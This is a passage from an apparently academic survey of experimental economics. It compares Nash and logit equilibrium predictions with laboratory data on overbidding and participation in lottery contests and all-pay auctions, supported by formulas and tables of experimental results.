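Decision noise, by contrast, brings in players who lose by bidding, and it turns the Nash cut-off into a gradual slope. In the lottery contest with five possible bids, λ = 0.2 and the rivals' total held at 37.5, Player 3 is active 46% of the time when they value the prize at 15, 58% at 30 and 72% at 45. With these five options, an exact best response would switch from no bid to a bid of 5 at a value of 42.5. Under the logit rule, the activity rate rises smoothly through 69% at that value.

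A weak player's bid alone therefore doesn't show decision noise, because it may be a sound response to a contest in which luck matters a great deal. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know the contest success function and check whether the bid loses money against the rivals' actual bids. Laboratory experiments make this possible because the experimenter sets the contest success function.

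Outcome noise may also make people's decisions noisier. Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013) compared two contests. In one, players split the prize in proportion to their spending. In the other, a lottery, each player's share of spending was their chance of winning the whole prize. The expected payoffs are the same, so a logit model with the same λ predicts the same bids in both. When players learned only their own earnings, average spending in the shared-prize contest settled at the equilibrium level, but players in the lottery kept spending heavily, and their total spending usually exceeded the value of the prize.

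A plausible reason is that when the result depends on a draw, players learn little from a single round's earnings about whether their bid was sensible. A player who bids too much and wins has no obvious cause for regret. If this explanation is right, λ is lower in the lottery version because the contest is harder to learn. But people may also enjoy winning a whole prize more than receiving a share of one, and the difference in spending is consistent with both explanations.

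### The activity rate depends on the menu of bids

Player 3's activity rate in the first example depends on which bids are possible, because each added bid takes some probability from the bid of zero. In the lottery contest, adding bids of 15 and 25 raises the rate from 58% to 64%, even though those bids lose 6.4 and 13 on average.

| Bids that Player 3 can make | Activity rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
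| 0, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 58% | 5.2 |
| 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 64% | 6.7 |
| Every whole number from 0 to 30 | 91% | 8.0 |
| Any amount from 0 to 30 | 100% | 8.3 |

The average bid is the steadier measure because it approaches a fixed value as the steps between bids get smaller, but it still depends on the highest bid allowed.

In a model of an experiment, the natural set of options is the list of bids that participants could make. Even then, the model may treat bids as separate options when people regard them as one. Someone who can bid in cents probably doesn't weigh 7.01 against 7.02, and may think of staying out as a different sort of decision from choosing an amount. A researcher can represent this by having the player first choose whether to bid and then how much. The predicted activity rate then no longer grows just because the contest allows finer bids, but this approach adds an assumption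 about how people think.

### A weak player who should have stayed out

Fehr and Schmid (2017), in *Exclusion in the all-pay auction*, ran an all-pay auction experiment in which one of three bidders stays out in Nash equilibrium. The 144 students played 50 rounds, with new groups and roles each round. In one version the three bidders valued the prize at 30, 16 and 15 points, and in the other at 51, 16 and 15. The computer barred the strongest bidder from about half the rounds, and the figures below come from the rounds with all three bidders.

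| | Strongest value 30: Nash | Strongest value 30: observed | Strongest value 51: Nash | Strongest value 51: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle bidder active | 53% | 28% | 31% | 32% |
| Weakest bidder active | 0 | 24% | 0 | 22% |
| Expected number of active bidders | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.31 | 1.54 |

The weakest bidder took part in nearly a quarter of the rounds. In the version with a strongest value of 30, this did not change the average number of bidders, because the middle bidder took part about half as often as predicted. The weakest bidder in effect made up for the shortfall, much as Player 3 did in the example with bids of 0 and 20. In the other version, the middle bidder behaved as predicted, so the weakest bidder's participation raised the average number of bidders.

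In the first version, the middle and weakest bidders valued the prize at 16 and 15 and faced nearly the same rivals. Nash equilibrium predicts that the middle bidder bids in more than half the auctions and the weakest in none. A logit rule gives similar probabilities to options with similar payoffs, so it predicts that the two bid at similar rates. The observed rates, 28% for the middle bidder and 24% for the weakest, are much closer to the logit prediction.

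The weakest bidders lost by bidding. When they took part in this version, they bid 7.1 points on average and won 20% of the time, which gained them an average of only 3 points. The loss of about 4 points was worth about 40 cents, and the experimenters paid out only 10 of the 50 rounds, so the expected loss was around 8 cents. Fehr and Schmid suggest that losses like these may have been too small to change people's behaviour, but they had not designed the experiment to test this. A direct test would vary the stakes and see whether weak bidders stay out more when mistakes cost more.

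The logit rule fits the number of zero bids badly. The students could bid to three decimal places, so thousands of small bids were available, yet the weakest bidders bid exactly zero 76% of the time. For a logit rule over all those bids to produce that many zeros, each extra thousandth of a point would have to cut a bid's probability by about three quarters. Positive bids would then be a few thousandths of a point, but they actually averaged 7.1 points. It looks more like the students first decided whether to compete and then chose how much to bid.

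The other difficulty is how the favourites bid. With a value of 30, they bid 16 or more in 63% of the rounds, usually just above 16, to make almost sure of winning. They earned 11 points on average from those bids and 14.9 from lower ones. Mistakes that lose many points should be less common than mistakes that lose few, but the favourites gave up nearly 4 points on average in most rounds. Fehr and Schmid think they did so to avoid losing the auction. Their high bids also hurt weaker contestants, since the favourites won 88% of the time instead of the predicted 73%.

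### Weak players who should have cut back

In a two-player lottery contest, neither player stays out in Nash equilibrium, so an unequal match can change how much the weaker player spends but not whether they take part. Drugov and Ryvkin argue that the theory of one-stage contests gives no robust basis for the "discouragement effect", the common view that an unequal match discourages the weaker player and lets the stronger one relax as well. In the lottery contest, for instance, total bids are half the harmonic mean of the two players' values for the prize. Changing the values from 80 and 80 to 100 and 60 lowers the total from 40 to 37.5, but changing them from 60 and 60 to 100 and 60 raises it from 30 to 37.5.

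In the second case, the weaker player's own bid falls only from 15 to 14.1. The same change in an all-pay auction cuts the weaker player's average bid from 30 to 18. A weak player in a lottery contest who fails to hold back against a stronger rival may therefore be departing only slightly from Nash equilibrium. Judging that departure requires knowing how large a cut the theory predicted.

Hörtnagl-Pozzo, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneity in rent-seeking contests with multiple stages*, designed a contest in which the predicted cuts were large. Four players competed in two pairs, and the winners met in a final for a prize of 240. In each match, both players bought balls that went into one box, and whoever owned the single ball drawn won. Low-cost players paid 1 per ball and high-cost players paid 2.5. Each of the 400 participants played 30 rounds and could spend up to 240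 per round. The results for the high-cost players were as follows.

| Match played by a high-cost player | Nash spending | Average spending |
|---|---|---|
| **First stage** | | |
| All four players have high costs | 15.0 | 33.1 |
| Against an equal, with a low-cost rival certain in the final | 4.9 | 28.0 |
| Against a low-cost rival | 2.8 | 29.1 |
| **Final** | | |
| All four players had high costs | 60.0 | 76.3 |
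| Against a low-cost rival, after beating an equal | 49.0 | 86.4 |
| Against a low-cost rival, after beating one already | 49.0 | 76.6 |
| Against an equal, after beating a low-cost rival | 60.0 | 87.9 |

Low-cost players generally adjusted their spending in the predicted direction. In the final, for example, they spent 83.5 when all the players had low costs but 64.1 against a high-cost rival who had beaten another high-cost player. High-cost players hardly adjusted. Neither of their first-stage reductions was statistically significant over the whole experiment, and in the final they spent at least as much against stronger rivals as against equals. With five sessions for each version, the comparisons could miss moderate differences, but the first-stage fall from 33.1 to 29.1 was much smaller than the predicted fall from 15.0 to 2.8.

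Decision noise could account for much of the overspending. The Nash bid of 2.8 was near the bottom of a range that went up to 240, so most mistakes had to be upward, and weaker players have more room above their Nash bids. The mistakes also cost players little. Given average spending, a high-cost finalist who faced a low-cost rival and spent 86.4 would have done best to spend about 36, which would have raised the expected payoff by roughly 10 units, or five cents at the experiment's exchange rate.

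Hörtnagl-Pozzo and colleagues prefer an emotional explanation, in which an underdog takes extra pleasure in beating a favourite. This would explain why high-cost players spent more than the theory predicts in a final against a low-cost rival, and why low-cost players showed no matching fear of losing to an underdog. It doesn't by itself explain the last row of the table, where both finalists have high costs and neither is the favourite. Those finalists spent 87.9, compared with 76.3 when all four players had high costs, though the Nash prediction is 60 in both cases.

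A logit model with a single λ for all players has trouble with that row too, because choices in the model depend only on future payoffs, which are identical in the two finals. The researchers suggest that past emotions carry over into the next match. Selection is another possibility. A high-cost player usually has to spend a lot to beat a low-cost one, so habitually heavy spenders may be overrepresented among the winners. If so, a model that lets people differ in their precision or their taste for winning might fit the data without emotional carry-over.

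Some experiments with unequal players find more of them competing than theory predicts, but Anderson and Stafford (2003), in *An Experimental Analysis of Rent Seeking under Varying Competitive Conditions*, found far fewer overall. They varied the number of potential contestants, made their costs unequal and charged some of them a fee to enter. Unequal costs and the fee both reduced the number of participants, as the theory predicts.

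That result is evidence against any general claim that people are too eager to compete. It may still be consistent with decision noise, which can lower participation as well as raise it. When most players take part in Nash equilibrium, most mistakes can be decisions to stay out, as they were for Player 2 in the example with bids of 0 and 20. Whether a plausible amount of noise could produce a shortfall as large as the one Anderson and Stafford found depends on how much their participants lost by staying out.

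## Noisy bidding when the highest bid wins

In an all-pay auction, a bid just below the highest wins nothing, so a small mistake can decide who gets the prize. *Rent Seeking with Bounded Rationality* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 1998) uses the logit rule to model bidders who all make mistakes and expect the others to make them too. With three or more equal bidders, noise makes token bids rarer and total bids larger than in Nash equilibrium. With unequal bidders, noise can make the weakest even less likely to win.

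### How rivals' noise smooths the chance of winning

If a single rival is certain to bid 40, a bid of 39 never wins and a bid of 41 always does. If the rival instead bids at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, a bid of 39 wins 39% of the time and a bid of 41 wins 41% of the time. The highest bid still wins, but for a player who doesn't know the rival's bid, the chance of winning rises gradually with the player's own bid. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004), in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, make the same point about first-price auctions, where the payoff jumps when one bid passes another but the expected payoff is smooth if the rivals' bids are spread smoothly.

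Let F(x) be the probability that a rival bids less than x. With N equal players who bid independently, a bid of x wins if all N − 1 rivals bid less, which happens with probability F(x)^(N−1). Against two rivals who bid uniformly at random between 0 and 100, a bid of 10 wins 1% of the time and a bid of 50 wins 25%. In a lottery contest the first units of a bid add the most to the chance of winning, but here they may add almost nothing, because a small bid has to beat every rival.

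### The solution for equal players

Suppose every player values the prize at V and can bid any amount from 0 to B. Ties then have probability zero, and the logit equilibrium follows in four steps.

1. A bid of x has expected payoff V·F(x)^(N−1) − x. The logit rule makes the density of bids proportional to the exponential of λ times this payoff, so f(x) = k · exp(λ(V·F(x)^(N−1) − x)) for some constant k.
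2. The density f is the slope of F. Moving everything that involves F to one side gives exp(−λV·F^(N−1)) dF = k · exp(−λx) dx.
3. Integrating from a bid of zero up to x turns the left side into the integral of exp(−λV·u^(N−1)) over u from 0 to F(x). The right side becomes k(1 − exp(−λx))/λ.
4. Nobody bids more than B, so F(B) = 1. Using this to eliminate k gives

∫₀^F(x) exp(−λV·u^(N−1)) du / ∫₀¹ exp(−λV·u^(N−1)) du = (1 − exp(−λx)) / (1 − exp(−λB))

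As F(x) goes from 0 to 1, the left side rises steadily from 0 to 1. Each bid x therefore has exactly one matching value of F(x), so there is exactly one symmetric logit equilibrium for each λ.

### Two bidders and three bidders

When two players can each bid at most the prize, V, the solution is F(x) = x/V. Each player is equally likely to bid any amount up to V, whatever the value of λ, and this is also the Nash equilibrium. Every bid breaks even on average against a rival who bids this way, so players gain nothing by choosing more carefully.

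A third player changes this. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium every bid must still break even, which requires F(x)² = x/V. For a prize of 100, a bid of 1 must win 1% of the time, so each rival must bid less than 1 10% of the time. Noisy players bid close to zero less often. The table shows the solution for three players, a prize of 100 and a maximum bid of 100.

| λV | Bids below 10 | Bids above 90 | Average total of the three bids |
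|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 10% | 10% | 150 |
| 5 | 16% | 13% | 139 |
| 10 | 20% | 12% | 128 |
| 20 | 24% | 10% | 119 |
| Infinity (Nash equilibrium) | 32% | 5% | 100 |

In the logit equilibrium at λV = 5, token bids are about half as common as in Nash equilibrium, and bids close to the full value of the prize are more than twice as common. A count of active players would not show this change, because nobody bids exactly zero in either equilibrium.

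Small bids do badly at λV = 5 because rivals rarely bid less. A bid of 10 wins 2.7% of the time instead of 10%, and loses 7.3 on average. A bid of 50 loses 18.8 on average. A bid of 100 always wins and so breaks even, and a bid of zero also breaks even. The density is therefore equal at the two ends and lower in between. The two peaks come from the limit on bids as well as from the auction's rule. If players could bid up to 200, the density at λV = 5 would fall steadily as bids rose from zero.

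### Where the predictions differ from Nash equilibrium

Anderson, Goeree and Holt prove that a unique logit equilibrium exists and that equal players bid in the same way in it. They also prove that dissipation rises with the number of players and with the cost of bidding. The predictions of Nash equilibrium differ on most of these points.

| | Nash equilibrium | Logit equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes, with randomised bids | Yes |
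| Uniqueness with three or more equals | No, there is a continuum | Yes |
| Equal players bid alike | In one equilibrium only | Always |
| More players | Total spending still equals the prize | Total spending rises |
| Higher cost per unit bid | Total spending still equals the prize | Total spending rises |
| Average total spending above the prize | Impossible | Possible |

Uniqueness and symmetry affect who takes part. Three equal players have a Nash equilibrium in which two of them bid at random between 0 and 100 and the third never bids. The third would win with a bid of 50 only a quarter of the time and lose 25 on average, so staying out is a best response. Baye and colleagues' continuum includes equilibria like this. Noise rules them out, because a player who follows the logit rule always has some chance of bidding, and two players with the same value and the same precision must have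 the same distribution of bids.

*The Logit Equilibrium* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 1999) extends the results on uniqueness and symmetry to other games in which payoffs depend on whose choice is higher or lower, including models of price competition.

Total spending rises with the number of players because noisy bidders do not cut their bids enough to offset the spending of the additional players. The next table uses λV = 5 and a maximum bid of 100, equal to the prize.

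| Players | Nash: average bid | Nash: total | Logit: average bid | Logit: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 50.0 | 100 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 100 | 46.3 | 139 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 42.3 | 169 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 100 | 33.6 | 269 |
| 12 | 8.3 | 100 | 29.8 | 357 |

If players best-respond exactly, their bids can't add up to more than the prize on average, because any player who expected a loss would not bid. The three noisy players each win 33.3 on average and pay 46.3, so each loses 13.

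Suppose that each unit bid costs 2 instead of 1 and that players can still bid up to 100 units. In the three-player Nash equilibrium, the average bid halves from 33.3 to 16.7 units, so total spending stays at 100. At λV = 5, the average bid falls by less than half, from 46.3 to 26.8 units, so total spending rises from 139 to 161. Large bids are costlier mistakes at the higher price, so players make fewer of them, but they pay more for each one they still make.

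Letting players spend up to 200 at the original cost has the same effect on spending, since the model depends only on what a bid costs and how much players can spend. With two players, this limit raises total spending in the logit equilibrium from 100 to about 113, with 14% of bids above the prize's value, V. Raising the limit above V doesn't change the Nash equilibrium, so the two-player logit and Nash equilibria match only when nobody can bid more than the prize is worth.

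The formula assumes that everyone's beliefs are correct, but bidders could also reach the same equilibrium by trial and error. In Anderson, Goeree and Holt's 2004 model, players keep moving their bids in the direction that raises their expected payoff, and move faster when the payoff rises more steeply, while random shocks also shift their bids. If the distribution of bids stops changing, it is the logit equilibrium, with λ equal to 2 divided by the variance of the shocks. Anderson, Goeree and Holt prove that the process is stable for potential games, in which a single function of everyone's choices captures each player's incentives.

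Bids may not settle, though. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) studies players who repeatedly make logit responses to each other's latest behaviour, and finds that all-pay auctions are more prone to instability than first-price auctions. The comparison covers bidders with private values who follow simple linear bidding rules, so it doesn't show that the equal-player solution above is unstable. Still, it is a reason to check whether bids in an experiment have stopped drifting before fitting an equilibrium to them.

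### When players value the prize differently

The same logit rule applies to unequal players, with each player's own value in the expected payoff. For any amount between zero and the bid limit, the stronger player is then more likely than the weaker one to bid above it. This is because wherever their cumulative distributions meet, the ratio of the stronger player's density to the weaker's increases with the bid, so the distributions can meet only at the lowest and highest possible bids. The result holds for any number of players when all have the same λ.

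With two players, dividing one player's density by the other's removes x and separates the variables again. A second integration gives two equations for the distributions F₁ and F₂:

(exp(λV₂F₁) − 1) / (exp(λV₂) − 1) = (exp(λV₁F₂) − 1) / (exp(λV₁) − 1)

(V₁F₂ − V₂F₁) / (V₁ − V₂) = (1 − exp(−λx)) / (1 − exp(−λB))

These equations can be used to compare how the two players respond when one becomes stronger. In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale derive the average bids in Nash equilibrium as V₂/2 for the stronger player and V₂²/(2V₁) for the weaker. Oddly, if the stronger player's value rises, that player's bids don't change, and the weaker player bids less. In the next table, Player 1's value rises from 60 to 100 while Player 2's stays at 60, with a highest bid of 100.

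| | Player 1's average bid: value 60 | Player 1's average bid: value 100 | Player 2's average bid: Player 1's value 60 | Player 2's average bid: Player 1's value 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.05 | 37.0 | 48.5 | 37.0 | 36.8 |
| λ = 0.2 | 30.7 | 40.8 | 30.7 | 26.5 |
| Nash equilibrium | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 |

With noise, Player 1 bids more when the prize is worth more to them. Player 2 cuts back much less than in Nash equilibrium, and hardly at all at λ = 0.05, so noise increases the weaker player's spending in this match. Noise also makes Player 2's token bids less common. At λ = 0.2, Player 2 bids less than 10 in 37% of contests, compared with 50% in Nash equilibrium, where most of those bids are exactly zero.

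A strong player can bid more after their own value rises even without decision noise. In *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions*, Ding (2026) considers bidders who know their own values but only the likely range of their rival's. Shifting one bidder's likely values upwards raises that bidder's bids or leaves them unchanged, although both bidders choose exact best responses. This explanation doesn't apply to experiments in which every bidder knows all the values.

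Player 3, who values the prize at 30, does worse against noisy rivals. If Players 1 and 2 bid as in their two-player logit equilibrium at λ = 0.2, a bid of 10 by Player 3 wins only 1.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% against their Nash bids. Most of the difference comes from Player 1, who bids less than 10 about 17% of the time in Nash equilibrium but only about 3% of the time in the logit equilibrium. Player 1 makes fewer low bids because Player 2's low bids are now spread just above zero, and Player 1 has to beat them.

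With the earlier bid options of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30, Player 3's activity rate at λ = 0.2 falls from 43% against the Nash bids to 36% against the noisy ones. It would be 34% even if the prize were worth nothing to Player 3, so noise still leads the excluded player to bid, but almost none of this participation comes from the prospect of winning. In the lottery contest with bids of 0 and 20, by contrast, the rivals' noise made bidding less costly for Player 3.

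The calculation for the all-pay auction has two limitations. Players 1 and 2 ignore Player 3's occasional bids, and the continuous range of bids gives Player 2 no separate option of staying out. If Player 2 often bid exactly zero, Player 1 could again win with small bids and would probably make more of them, which would give Player 3 a better chance.

A limit on bids can bring weak players in without any noise. A strong player can no longer outbid the others once they bid the limit, so the winner is drawn at random from those who bid it. For Nash equilibrium with values of 100, 60 and 30, Che and Gale's analysis implies that Players 1 and 2 always bid the limit when it is between 10 and 30. Player 2 is then always active, instead of 60% of the time, and if the limit is above 24, total bids are higher than without one. When the limit is below 10, all three players can bid it, since a one-in-three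 chance of a prize Player 3 values at 30 is worth more than the bid.

### What bidders do in experiments

Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006), in *All-Pay Auctions: An Experimental Study*, tested the predictions about the number of players. They had groups of 4, 8 and 12 people bid repeatedly for a prize worth the same known amount to everyone. Bids totaled roughly two to three times the value of the prize. Larger groups produced higher totals in the early rounds, but after a few rounds the total no longer depended on group size.

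Nash equilibrium correctly implies that group size doesn't affect total bids in the later rounds, but it puts that total equal to the prize. The logit equilibrium allows totals well above the prize, but with a fixed λ they should rise steeply with group size. At λV = 5, with bids capped at the prize, the predicted total is 1.7 times the prize with 4 players and 3.6 times with 12. Groups of four can't reach 2.5 times the prize in this model unless some players bid more than the prize is worth. Even if all four chose entirely at random under that cap, their bids would total only twice the prize on average.

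A logit model could match equal totals across the groups by giving players in larger groups a higher λ. But the model doesn't explain why those players would choose more precisely, and it predicts little if λ changes with each version of the experiment. A competing explanation for the high totals is that players reason only a few steps ahead about their rivals' bids.

The two-player prediction fits the experimental evidence better. Allison, Lepore and Shafran (2016), in *Prize Scarcity and Bidding Behavior in All-Pay Contests with Multiple Prizes*, observe that most earlier experiments with three or more bidders found overbidding, but that two experiments found none in their two-bidder versions. The logit equilibrium predicts this pattern if people rarely bid more than the prize is worth.

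Allison and colleagues' own experiment is a sharper test because it includes a case in which noise should reduce bids. Each of the 138 students played 40 rounds of one version of the contest, with randomly changing rivals. The three versions had three bidders for one prize of 800 tokens, three bidders for two prizes of 400 each, and six bidders for two prizes of 800 each. The highest bidders won the prizes, and nobody could win more than one. The Nash prediction for the average bid is 266.7 tokens in every version.

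When two of three bidders win a prize, a player needs to outbid only one rival. The average Nash bid is then two thirds of a prize's value, above the midpoint of the range from zero to that value. Noise pulls bids towards the midpoint, so it should lower the average bid. With one prize for three bidders, the average Nash bid is one third of the prize's value, so noise should raise it.

The next table gives the logit equilibrium at λ = 0.0125 per token, with no bids above a prize's value. At this λ, the model matches the average bid in the first version, so only the other two versions test it. "High bids" are those above 95% of a prize's value.

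| | Average bid: Nash | Average bid: logit | Average bid: observed | High bids: Nash | High bids: logit | High bids: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bidders, 1 prize of 800 | 267 | 342 | 341 | 3% | 8% | 17% |
| 3 bidders, 2 prizes of 400 | 267 | 220 | 205 | 22% | 3% | 5% |
| 6 bidders, 2 prizes of 800 | 267 | 356 | 354 | 7% | 14% | 26% |

The same λ predicts the average bid almost exactly with six bidders, and it predicts most of the underbidding when two of three bidders win. Bids chosen at random between zero and the value of a prize average 400, 200 and 400, so almost any kind of noise would move bids in the right direction. The logit rule adds a fairly accurate prediction of how far they move with six bidders.

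The logit equilibrium is less accurate about how the bids are spread. In the two versions with overbidding, students made high bids about twice as often as it predicts. Allison and colleagues found that these bids account for the overbidding, and that many others were at or near zero. If bids are capped at the value of the prize, the predicted distribution also has two peaks, but the observed upper peak is larger. The students could bid up to 2,000 tokens, although the instructions mentioned no maximum. If the model allows bids that high, the predicted upper peak in the one-prize version disappears at the λ in the table.

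Bidding also changed over the 40 rounds. In one session with three bidders and one prize, total bids started at an estimated 2.2 times the prize, and by the end the estimate for that version was 1.2 times. In the model, λ rose as the students gained experience, so the value in the table averages much noisier early rounds with less noisy later ones. With three bidders, Allison and colleagues' estimates for the end of the experiment are still significantly above the Nash prediction for one prize and significantly below it for two. Experience therefore reduced the overbidding but did not remove the effect of the number of prizes.

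## Equal contestants in lottery contests: overbidding alongside more near-zero bids

When all N players in a lottery contest value the prize at V, each of them bids (N − 1)V/N² in Nash equilibrium. Everyone is active in this equilibrium, so noise can only reduce the number of active players. Experiments find that some equal players bid almost nothing, but the average bid is usually well above the Nash prediction.

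Economists call it overbidding when the average bid is above the Nash bid. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments on lottery contests between equals and found significant overbidding in 28 of them. The median excess over the Nash bid was 72%. Bids also range from zero to the maximum, although the theory predicts a single amount. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, named this pattern overspreading.

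The logit rule predicts bids spread above and below the Nash bid because most wrong bids earn only slightly less than the best one. Suppose that four players compete for a prize of 120. The Nash bid is 22.5, which earns 7.5 on average. If the others bid 22.5, a player who bids 45 still earns 3 on average, and a player who bids zero earns nothing. At λ = 0.05, a bid of 45 is then 80% as likely as the Nash bid, and a bid of zero is 69% as likely.

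A player loses less by staying out when the group is larger. Each player's expected payoff in Nash equilibrium is V/N², and a player who bids nothing gives it up. For a prize of 1,000, that payoff is 250 with two players, 62.5 with four and about 12 with nine. If λ times the prize is 5.7, a zero bid is 24% as likely as the Nash bid with two players, 70% with four and 93% with nine. These figures assume that rivals bid the Nash amount. If they overbid, a player loses even less by staying out.

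### A low peak and a long upper tail

As noted earlier, the logit density of bids in a lottery contest has a single peak. If X is the rivals' total bid, the slope of the density at a bid of x is

f′(x) = λ · f(x) · [V · E(X/(x + X)²) − 1]

where E is the average over the rivals' possible totals. The expression in square brackets falls steadily as x grows, so it can equal zero only once, which is how Lim and colleagues prove the result. If the brackets are already negative at a bid of zero, the peak is at zero.

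The peak is at the player's best reply to the rivals' noisy bids. With two players, it can't be higher than the Nash bid of V/4, because X/(x + X)² is never more than 1/(4x), so the expression in brackets is negative for every bid above V/4. With more players, the Nash bid is below V/4, and the peak could be above it if the rivals bid too little. But noise usually makes them bid too much, and in Lim and colleagues' calculations for groups of two, four and nine, the peak is below the Nash bid.

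In an extreme case, the prize is 1,000 and rivals choose their bids at random between 0 and 1,200. The best reply to one such rival is about 172, below the Nash bid of 250. Against three of them, the best reply is to bid nothing, because the first unit bid costs 1 and adds only about 0.65 to the expected winnings.

The average bid can still exceed the Nash bid, because players have much more room to overbid than to underbid. With nine players and a prize of 1,000, the Nash bid is 99, so a player who can spend 1,200 can bid at most 99 too little but as much as 1,101 too much. Large bids are fairly rare because they are costly, but each one raises the average a lot.

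### Groups of two, four and nine

Lim and colleagues tested these predictions with 156 participants, who each played ten rounds. Each participant's group size stayed the same throughout, but the computer formed new groups every round. Participants received 1,200 tokens per round and could bid any number of them for a prize of 1,000 tokens, worth $10. After each round they learned the others' total bid, their own chance of winning and the result of the draw. One randomly chosen round determined their pay.

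| | 2 players | 4 players | 9 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bid | 250 | 188 | 99 |
| Average bid | 331 | 300 | 326 |
| Total bids as a share of the prize | 66% | 120% | 293% |
| Best reply to the actual bids | 211 | 121 | 0 |
| Expected loss from bidding zero instead of the best reply | 257 | 34 | 0 |
| Fitted λ, per dollar | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

Average bids did not differ significantly between the group sizes. Three sessions per size are too few to detect small differences, and the session averages for groups of nine ranged from 251 to 380. But the Nash bid falls by almost half from four players to nine, and average bids showed no sign of such a fall. As a result, groups of nine spent almost three times the value of the prize.

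Participants spent about as much on average in groups of nine as in groups of two. In larger groups, more participants bid zero or close to it, but more also made very large bids, and the two changes roughly cancelled out in the average. A smaller share of participants made a serious bid in groups of nine than in groups of two.

In Nash equilibrium, all nine players in a group would bid, but once the others have overbid, a player's best reply is to bid nothing. Eight players together bid about 2,600 tokens, so the first token bid by a ninth would have brought in only about 0.4 tokens. Weak players stay out of a contest when the prize is worth less than their rivals' total bid, and here that condition applied to everyone. The average participant lost about 215 tokens per round by competing.

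In groups of four, variation in the rivals' bids gave participants some reason to compete. If the other three had always bid 900 in total, the best reply would have been about 49. But their total varied, and a moderate bid had a good chance of winning when the total was low, so the best reply was 121. A participant who bid nothing instead of 121 gave up only 34 tokens, or 34 cents if that round counted for pay.

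The logit equilibrium fits well if λ can differ between group sizes. With the values in the table, it predicts average bids of 345, 307 and 321 for the three group sizes, all within 5% of the actual averages. It also reproduces the low peak and the long upper tail. (A noisy cognitive hierarchy model fits slightly better.)

However, Lim and colleagues reject the hypothesis that λ is the same for every group size. With the λ for groups of four, a logit equilibrium with nine players has an average bid of about 230. Noise at that level raises the average bid from 99 to 230, and the lower λ for groups of nine accounts for the rest of the increase. The model does not explain why λ should be lower in larger groups here, when matching the all-pay auction results would require a higher λ in larger groups.

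When participants in groups of two changed their bids, 65% of the changes were towards the best reply to the previous round's bids. The figure was 58% in groups of four and 49% in groups of nine, which is no better than chance. Participants saw the same information on the screen in every version, and the best reply depends only on the rivals' total bid. Lim and colleagues conclude that learning was harder in groups of nine.

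Participants also repeated their previous bid 37–39% of the time. Someone who drew a new bid each round from the fitted distribution for groups of four would repeat the last one only about 13% of the time, if bids are rounded to the nearest hundred. So the logit equilibrium can describe a group's bids fairly well without describing how each person chooses them.

Anderson and Stafford, by contrast, generally found lower bids in larger groups. Their participants chose bids for several group sizes in one sitting, whereas participants in Lim and colleagues' experiment saw only one size. Seeing several sizes may have led participants to think that group size ought to matter.

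### Why the budget moves the average

In Nash equilibrium, the budget has no effect as long as players can afford the Nash bid. In a logit equilibrium, the budget matters because noise pulls the average bid towards the midpoint of the possible range, which is half the budget, as in the all-pay auction. Noise therefore tends to raise the average bid if half the budget is more than the Nash bid, and to lower it if it is less. When the budget equals the prize, half the budget is always at least twice the Nash bid, so noise leads to overbidding.

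Sheremeta tested this in *Essays on Experimental Investigation of Lottery Contests* (2009), using a contest with four players, a prize of 120 and a Nash bid of 22.5. The average bid was 30.0 when the budget was 60, and fell to 21.6, slightly below the Nash bid, when the budget was 40. Sheremeta compares these results with a matching contest in *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests* (2010), where the budget was 120 and the average bid was 34.1.

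The next table compares these averages with a logit equilibrium at λ = 0.05. Players in the model can bid only multiples of 20, which simplifies the calculation but makes the Nash bid 20 instead of 22.5.

| Budget | Average under random choice | Average in logit equilibrium | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| 60 | 30 | 27.6 | 30.0 |
| 120 | 60 | 34.2 | 34.1 |

A single λ comes close to all three averages. λ times the prize is 6 here, close to Lim and colleagues' 6.4 in groups of two and 5.7 in groups of four. In the model, doubling the budget from 60 to 120 has a modest effect because the additional bids are so costly that players rarely choose them.

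In the model, each player bids zero about 23% of the time at all three budgets, so on average about 3.1 of the four players are active. The budget changes how much the players spend but has almost no effect on how many of them take part. (The level of 23% depends on the coarse menu of bids.)

The model fits individual bids much less well. When Sheremeta estimated λ from all the bids made with a budget of 60, he got practically zero, which would mean that payoffs had no influence. With a budget of 40, the estimate was 0.009, and he could not reject random choice either. One likely reason is that many participants bid either nothing or the whole budget. A logit density for a lottery contest has only one peak, so it can't match a distribution with peaks at both ends, and its best fit may be a flat line. A λ of zero would also predict an average bid of 60 when the budget is 120, far above the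 observed 34.1.

The model did better in contests between two players for a prize of 60, with a budget of 60. The average bid was 19.7, compared with a Nash bid of 15. Sheremeta could reject the hypothesis that players chose at random. The estimated λ times the prize was about 6.5, almost the same as in Lim and colleagues' groups of two.

Only 12 people, in one session, had the budget of 40. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, ran a larger test with about 90 participants at each budget. Groups of three competed for a prize of 180 over 25 rounds, and the Nash bid was 40. The average bid rose from 46.4 to 69.5 when the budget rose from 90 to 180, as a logit equilibrium would predict, but fell to 45.9 when the budget rose to 540.

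Noise doesn't explain why bids were lower with a budget of 540 than with a budget of 180. The larger budget leaves room for larger mistakes, so bids should have stayed the same or risen. Baik and colleagues suspected that participants with a large budget felt richer and cared less about winning the prize. To test this, they ran a version with a budget of 180 and a separate payment of 360 tokens that participants could not bid. The average bid was 46.6, about the same as with the budget of 540.

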